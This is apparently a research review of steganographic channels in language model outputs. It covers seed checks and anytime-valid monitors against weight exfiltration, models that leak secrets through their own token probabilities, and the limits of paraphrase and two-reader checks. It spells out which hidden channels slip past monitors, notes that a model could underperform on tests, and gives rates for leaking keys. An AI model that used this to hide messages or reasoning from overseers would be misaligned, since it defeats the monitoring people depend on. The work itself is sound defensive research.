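Rinberg and colleagues developed seed checks to stop the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In their scenario, the thief controls the server that runs the model, can send any tokens, and has an accomplice outside who receives the answers. The defender has a separate, trusted verification machine and a tamper-proof log of all inputs, outputs and seeds, and selects answers to check in a way the thief can't predict. The analysis excludes timing and other side channels.

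The paper's threat model lets outside users set the seed, which contradicts an appendix that requires randomness the attacker can neither choose nor influence. The appendix must be right, at least for the server, because a server that could try several seeds could use Alice's method of redrawing until the answer has the desired bit, and every answer would pass the check.

To allow for honest noise, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely it is that an honest server would have produced a given token from the given seed. They have two estimators for this:

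- For Gumbel-max decoders, the estimator assumes that the scores vary by a small, normally distributed amount and calculates how often the token would win.
- Other decoders divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities and choose the token whose part contains a random number u. For these, the estimator places a narrow bell curve around u and measures how much of it falls in the token's part.

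The experiments used only the first estimator. It gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honest tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model, so the researchers added a second test based on the model's own ranking. A token with a good score is "safe". A token with a bad score is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices (the top 8, for example) and "dangerous" otherwise. At each position, the thief can then send at most log2(number of safe tokens) bits, or 3 bits if the token is suspicious and the cutoff is 8.

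They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 chat prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5% of the information remains extractable, which slows a thief down by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

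That factor compares the check with no defence. A theft in one day is possible only if every bit of traffic is stolen data, and an appendix gives the corresponding baseline as about 16 bits per token, of which 0.5% is about 0.08 bits. In Pang and Bai's experiments, a sender who preserved the model's distribution could hide only 0.67 to 1.6 bits per token in answers to questions. The seed check would reduce that sender's capacity by a factor of roughly 8 to 20, although the models differ and the comparison is only approximate.

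The per-token false-positive rate is also unclear. The abstract puts it below 10^−2 (1%), but the list of contributions gives 10^−2 per cent (0.01%). If mistakes were independent, a rate of 1% would flag at least one token in over 99% of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 0.01% would still do so in about 5%. An operator therefore can't treat every flagged token as an attack under either reading, and Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how to combine the evidence.

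They also prove limits for a case in which the accomplice doesn't know the seed. If 2% of positions leave a choice between two tokens and the rest leave none, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token for a server that can't search through many possible answers. Another theorem covers a server that has to commit to each token before it learns the next random numbers. That limit should be stricter, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same figures. Calculating the capacity directly from the situation described gives about 0.0003 bits, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

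### A second test of seed checks

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that sounds the alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Within 250 answers, it raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest streams for each of four models. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. Such a thief chose among the model's top tokens, which count as suspicious at worst, whereas honest noise occasionally produced a low-ranked token.

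Their alternative accumulates evidence over whole answers. For each answer, the monitor records whether any mismatch occurred where the prescribed token had won by a wide margin, since noise rarely causes one there. The evidence starts at 1 and grows when answers with such mismatches are more frequent than in a sample of honest answers. On honest traffic, the evidence has an expected value of at most 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200. With an allowance for errors in the honest sample, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

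The monitor caught the thief who lacked the seed in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because it sends the prescribed token for a 0 and the runner-up for a 1 only where the two are nearly tied, which is where honest mismatches also occur. The table shows the results for the fastest version of this attack.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 answers |
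|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The thief could hide more in the output of the two models with more noise in their honest output. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. All the simulated streams for each setting are drawn from the same 250 answers. The limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts and software stay like those in the honest sample, a condition that a thief's accomplice could violate by choosing unusual prompts.

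At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte of weights from Qwen3-30B-A3B would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but stealing a 128-bit key would take only about 4,200, or 15 answers of the average length in the test. Random checks are also less effective against small secrets. If 1% of messages are malicious, 460 random checks will find at least one with 99% confidence, according to Rinberg and colleagues. But an overseer who checks a random 5% of all answers has a 46% chance of missing all 15 that contain the key.

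In this test, the thief's accomplice needed the probabilities of the top candidate tokens to decode the message, and some commercial services don't provide them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that this blocks their decoder, but that a slower code could work from the text alone.

### Combining the checks, and what passes both

Seed checks and canonical forms remove different sources of entropy, so a designer can use both. The verifier first recomputes the original trace, and the converter then rewrites it. In the toy format, suppose numerical noise leaves a choice between two routes in one trace out of fifty, and the verifier rejects every other deviation. After the conversion, the sender can use only those choices, which carry at most 0.02 bits per trace on average. Sending the 128-bit key would then take at least 6,400 traces.

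Rinberg and colleagues also suggest requiring the server to pick by a fixed rule, such as taking the alphabetically first token, when several tokens are plausible for the given seed. This amounts to a canonical form for near-ties. It would remove most of the remaining freedom, although two machines might still disagree about whether a borderline token is plausible.

All these figures apply to a sender who interferes with the decoder. A seed check confirms that the tokens came from the recorded model, prompt and seed, but it doesn't show why the model gave them high scores. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defence if a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. If the model's own scores favour the third route whenever it has a certain secret to pass on, the verifier computes the same scores and gets the same tokens. The trace then passes with no mismatches, and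 the converter leaves the route unchanged.

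## When the model itself is the sender

A model whose scores depend on a secret passes every seed check, because nobody has tampered with the decoder. A thief on the server who controls the decoder can see the model's probabilities and then choose any likely token. The model only sets the probabilities from which the decoder draws the token.

The secret could be a password in the model's instructions or a fact from its training data. The receiver could be a person, another model, or the same model later in the trace. The calculation is the same whether or not anyone intended the secret to get out.

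### Setting probabilities instead of choosing tokens

Let M be the secret and S the trace for one fixed problem. A receiver who knows how the model responds to each secret learns

I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M)

bits on average. H(S | M) is the sampling entropy, which a designer measures by running the same prompt many times. H(S) is the entropy of the traces when the secret varies as well. The sampling entropy has a minus sign because the decoder's random draws are noise for the model, whereas they give a thief who controls the decoder room for a message.

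The toy format's four solution routes show how little we can learn about this second sender from the sampling entropy. In this example, the converter has already removed every other choice, and all secrets are equally likely.

| How the route depends on the secret | Sampling entropy (bits) | Entropy over all secrets (bits) | Hidden bits per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all; probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 |
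| Each of four secrets gives a different route probability 0.7 | 1.36 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Each of four secrets fixes a different route | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Seven of ten secrets fix the usual route, the other three fix one rarer route each | 0 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

The first two models have the same sampling entropy, but only the second reveals anything. The last two have no sampling entropy and reveal the most.

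No model can therefore send more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of different traces the receiver could see, which is 2 bits after conversion and 61.2 bits before it. The 5.65 bits of Shannon entropy calculated for the unconverted format are a limit only if the model's traces, averaged over all secrets, have to match the ordinary distribution.

Language models are not naturally good at controlling the probabilities of their outputs, which they must do to match a distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to sample from a given distribution often produce outputs that are far from it. Fine-tuning brought the outputs of 12 models substantially closer, even for families of distributions absent from the training data. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a similar mismatch between the distribution a model describes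 and the one it samples from, even for a single yes-or-no event. This weakness would make it hard for a model to imitate an outside reference, but developers can evidently train much of it away.

### What counts as ordinary output

When the decoder has been tampered with, the cover distribution is clearly what the same model produces with an honest decoder. When the model itself is the sender, defining the cover distribution as the model's own output makes the security definition trivial, because C and S are then the same distribution and their relative entropy is zero. If the overseer used this definition, even a model that put a password into every trace would count as perfectly secure.

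A meaningful test for steganography needs a reference from outside the model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* calls it circular to collect "benign" traces from the model itself, because the overseer would first have to know which traces hide something.

One candidate is a second model that the overseer trusts. Suppose it takes the usual route in 70% of traces, while the model under test does so in 60% and divides the rest equally. The relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per trace, so a few hundred traces are enough to detect the difference. But the difference may be harmless, since ordinary reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. The comparison can also miss a real leak. Over many secrets, the last model in the table matches the trusted model's 70% exactly and still reveals 1.36 bits per trace.

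Another candidate is a specification of what the trace may depend on. For the toy format, it could allow the route to depend on the word problem but not on a password elsewhere in the prompt. The overseer can test this by changing the password but not the problem, then comparing the routes. All three leaking models in the table would fail if the overseer tried enough passwords.

This test also has limits. Changing any text in a prompt can alter a model's answer, so the overseer has to compare the effect of swapping the secret with the effect of changing other irrelevant text. A secret in the weights is much harder to swap than one in the prompt.

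### Comparing two readers

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* uses a trusted reader as the reference, so it needs no cover distribution. The Receiver may know a hidden code. The Sentinel has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. Each attempts a task without the trace and again with it. If the trace improves their results by I_rec and I_sen, the steganographic gap is

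Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and the normalised gap is 1 − I_sen/I_rec. If accuracy rises by 40 percentage points for the Receiver and 10 for the Sentinel, the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75.

In one experiment, the Receiver was a model trained to track coin flips in code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of the code words, 0.29 when the Sentinel had been trained on a smaller code, and about zero when the Sentinel and Receiver were the same model. Because the measure depends on what the readers do, it can reveal a message even if the text has exactly the cover distribution.

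It also treats openly readable signals differently. In another experiment, a model learned to write summaries of loan applications whose tone gave away the decision. An untrained model predicted the decision from these summaries as accurately as the trained one, about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. A statistical comparison with the untrained model's own summaries might have flagged them.

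The gap depends on the choice of task. A leaked password doesn't help anyone solve the word problem, so the gap for that task would be zero even if each trace revealed 2 bits. To detect the leak, the overseer has to anticipate it and make guessing the password the task. The overseer also needs to be able to test the Receiver, which is realistic when the model is its own receiver but not when the receiver is an unknown accomplice. The paper adds that a Receiver could deliberately underperform or act on the message only after the test. A positive gap may also just mean that the Sentinel is less capable.

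The paper also criticises a check that Anthropic has used, which takes as its reference a base model without the later training. The check compares the base model's performance after it learns from original traces or from paraphrased ones. If performance differs, the originals may have contained encoded reasoning, or the paraphraser may just have left out useful steps. If it doesn't, the encoding may have survived paraphrasing, or the base model may have failed to learn it.

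### Greedy decoding does not make the trace expected

With greedy decoding, the sampling entropy H(S | M) is zero, and the equation above becomes I(M; S) = H(S). The receiver sees all the variation that the secret causes in the trace, with no sampling noise. In the unconverted toy format, each trace could carry up to 61 bits about the secret, so three traces could hold a 128-bit key.

An overseer who checks only the grammar can't predict which valid trace will appear. Rerunning the model shows which trace to expect, apart from small numerical differences that Rinberg and colleagues note can occur even at zero temperature. Rerunning doesn't show why the model produced that trace rather than another valid one.

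Greedy decoding also removes a useful warning sign. At normal temperature, the first model in the table varies its route across repeats of a prompt, but the last model never does. With greedy decoding, neither model's route varies.

### What can be secret from an overseer who has the weights

The security proofs for shared-key methods assume the overseer knows everything except the key. If the model is the sender, the key has to be in its weights or its prompt, and the developer has both, so the proofs offer no protection against the developer. In practice, the developer may be unable to find a key among billions of weights, but that depends on the tools for inspecting models and isn't a mathematical guarantee.

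Von Ahn and Hopper showed that the sender doesn't need a secret key. The receiver creates two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. In their example, a newspaper reporter publishes a key every day, and a government employee uses it to leak a story.

Alice uses the public key to encrypt her message into ciphertext that looks like random bits. A public function f assigns one bit to every document, and both values must be almost equally likely. Alice draws documents until she gets one whose bit matches the next bit of the ciphertext. If f is perfectly balanced, she sends document d with probability ½ × p(d)/½ = p(d), the same as an ordinary writer. Repeated draws are safe here because f is balanced for every history.

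Von Ahn and Hopper prove that if the probability of each bit is within ε of one half, an efficient overseer's advantage is at most the advantage of some efficient attack on the encryption, plus ε for each bit of ciphertext. This holds even if the overseer knows the public key and can sample from the channel.

When a format is very predictable, f must combine many steps to be nearly balanced. If the model puts the two numbers in one order 99% of the time, no function of a single step comes close to being balanced. If f instead records whether the number of unusual orders in 1,000 independent steps is odd or even, the imbalance falls to about one in a billion. Alice would then need 125 toy traces for each bit of ciphertext.

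The method also gives up security against an overseer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the private key from the public one and decode the message as Bob does. Von Ahn and Hopper therefore call public-key steganography "information-theoretically impossible" and prove only computational security.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) gives a related theorem for language models. The theorem assumes an idealised hash function and requires that outputs of some manageable length have high min-entropy. A narrow format may meet the min-entropy requirement only over long outputs or many traces.

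These theorems concern a program that encrypts the message and controls the draws, so their implications for a model with an honest decoder have to be inferred. The developer couldn't decrypt the message with a public key found in the weights, as they could with a shared key. However, von Ahn and Hopper's proof assumes that the overseer doesn't see the random numbers used for encryption. A model has no private random numbers, so the developer can repeat its computation and see how each secret changes the token probabilities. The developer could then discover that the route depends on the password, even if they couldn't read the message.

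Von Ahn and Hopper make a similar distinction when they discuss hidden functions in software. They claim that a backdoor built with their method would be undetectable "via input/output behavior", but this claim doesn't cover someone who examines the program.

They also consider an overseer who sends texts to Bob and watches whether he reacts. To protect him, Alice includes a digital signature in the hidden message, and Bob ignores any text without one. Alice needs a secret signing key for this. If the model were Alice, the developer would again have that key too.

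### Carrying a message and computing in hidden form

The entropy bound limits how many bits a trace can transmit, but it doesn't show that a model can transmit any. Even to pass on a message it already has, a model must encode the message in its choices while writing a valid trace.

Hidden computation is a harder task. A model might write about one problem while working through a second, hiding the second problem's intermediate results in the text. It would have to calculate each result, hide it, read it back and use it for the next step.

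A converter that rewrites the finished trace does not limit hidden computation, because the model reads its own original tokens as it writes. To limit it, the designer would have to convert each step before the model continues. Some intermediate results can also stay in the model's activations and never appear in the text, so no bound on the trace's entropy applies to them.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested three methods of teaching models to hide a given message and to compute in hidden form. Models learned to hide messages under all three methods. For most tasks, they learned to compute in hidden form under only one, but all three methods succeeded on a cover task with many arbitrary choices. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, measured both abilities with prompting alone. Some models could hide short sequences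 they were given, but none could reliably reason in hidden form. Karpov attributes this failure to the difficulty of doing both jobs at once, not to a lack of channel capacity.

The exception involving arbitrary choices matters for symbolic formats. A grammar can remove almost all freedom of wording but leave a regular series of choices, such as which of several equivalent steps to try next. Such a format could be a convenient place to hide a computation even if it has low entropy per token.

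Tests of whether one model can recover another's message can err in both directions. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,200 responses in which three models were supposed to hide messages. In 168 of them, a program could reconstruct the message even though the decoding model had failed. In 706, the message was recoverable from patterns that the instructions hadn't explicitly specified. A program can check only for patterns its developers have thought of, so a negative result doesn't prove that a text contains no message.

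Tailor and colleagues also changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts. The decoding model returned the original message 44 times and the new one four times. In those 44 cases, it was evidently not decoding the text accurately, yet an ordinary test would have counted them as successes.

### Capacity or demonstrated ability?

Capacity suits a designer who wants a worst-case guarantee. Rinberg and colleagues use it to limit what even a capable attacker could send. This limit doesn't depend on the skill of today's models, and it still holds if someone finds a better encoding. When the model is the sender, though, the guarantee has to rest on the log-count or an enforced outside reference, because the model can reveal 2 bits per trace even when the sampling entropy is zero.

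The objection is that nearly every useful format fails such a standard. Any format that leaves the model a real choice has some capacity, and a figure like 61.2 bits doesn't show whether the model can use any of it. Someone deciding whether to deploy a particular model will reasonably ask how much of that capacity it can use after serious attempts to bring out the ability. If those attempts repeatedly fail, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks the ability. The evidence becomes weaker when developers retrain the model, and it is worth little if the model underperformed on purpose.

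Whether to rely more on a capacity limit or on direct tests depends on the threat. A capacity limit is the safer guide when a model might pass on a secret it knows. This is easier than hidden reasoning, some models can already do it, and a 128-bit key is short enough to make even a small channel dangerous. For hidden reasoning, direct tests are more informative, provided they include formats with convenient arbitrary choices. Capacity poorly predicts what current models can do there, because they often fail even when the format has plenty of room.
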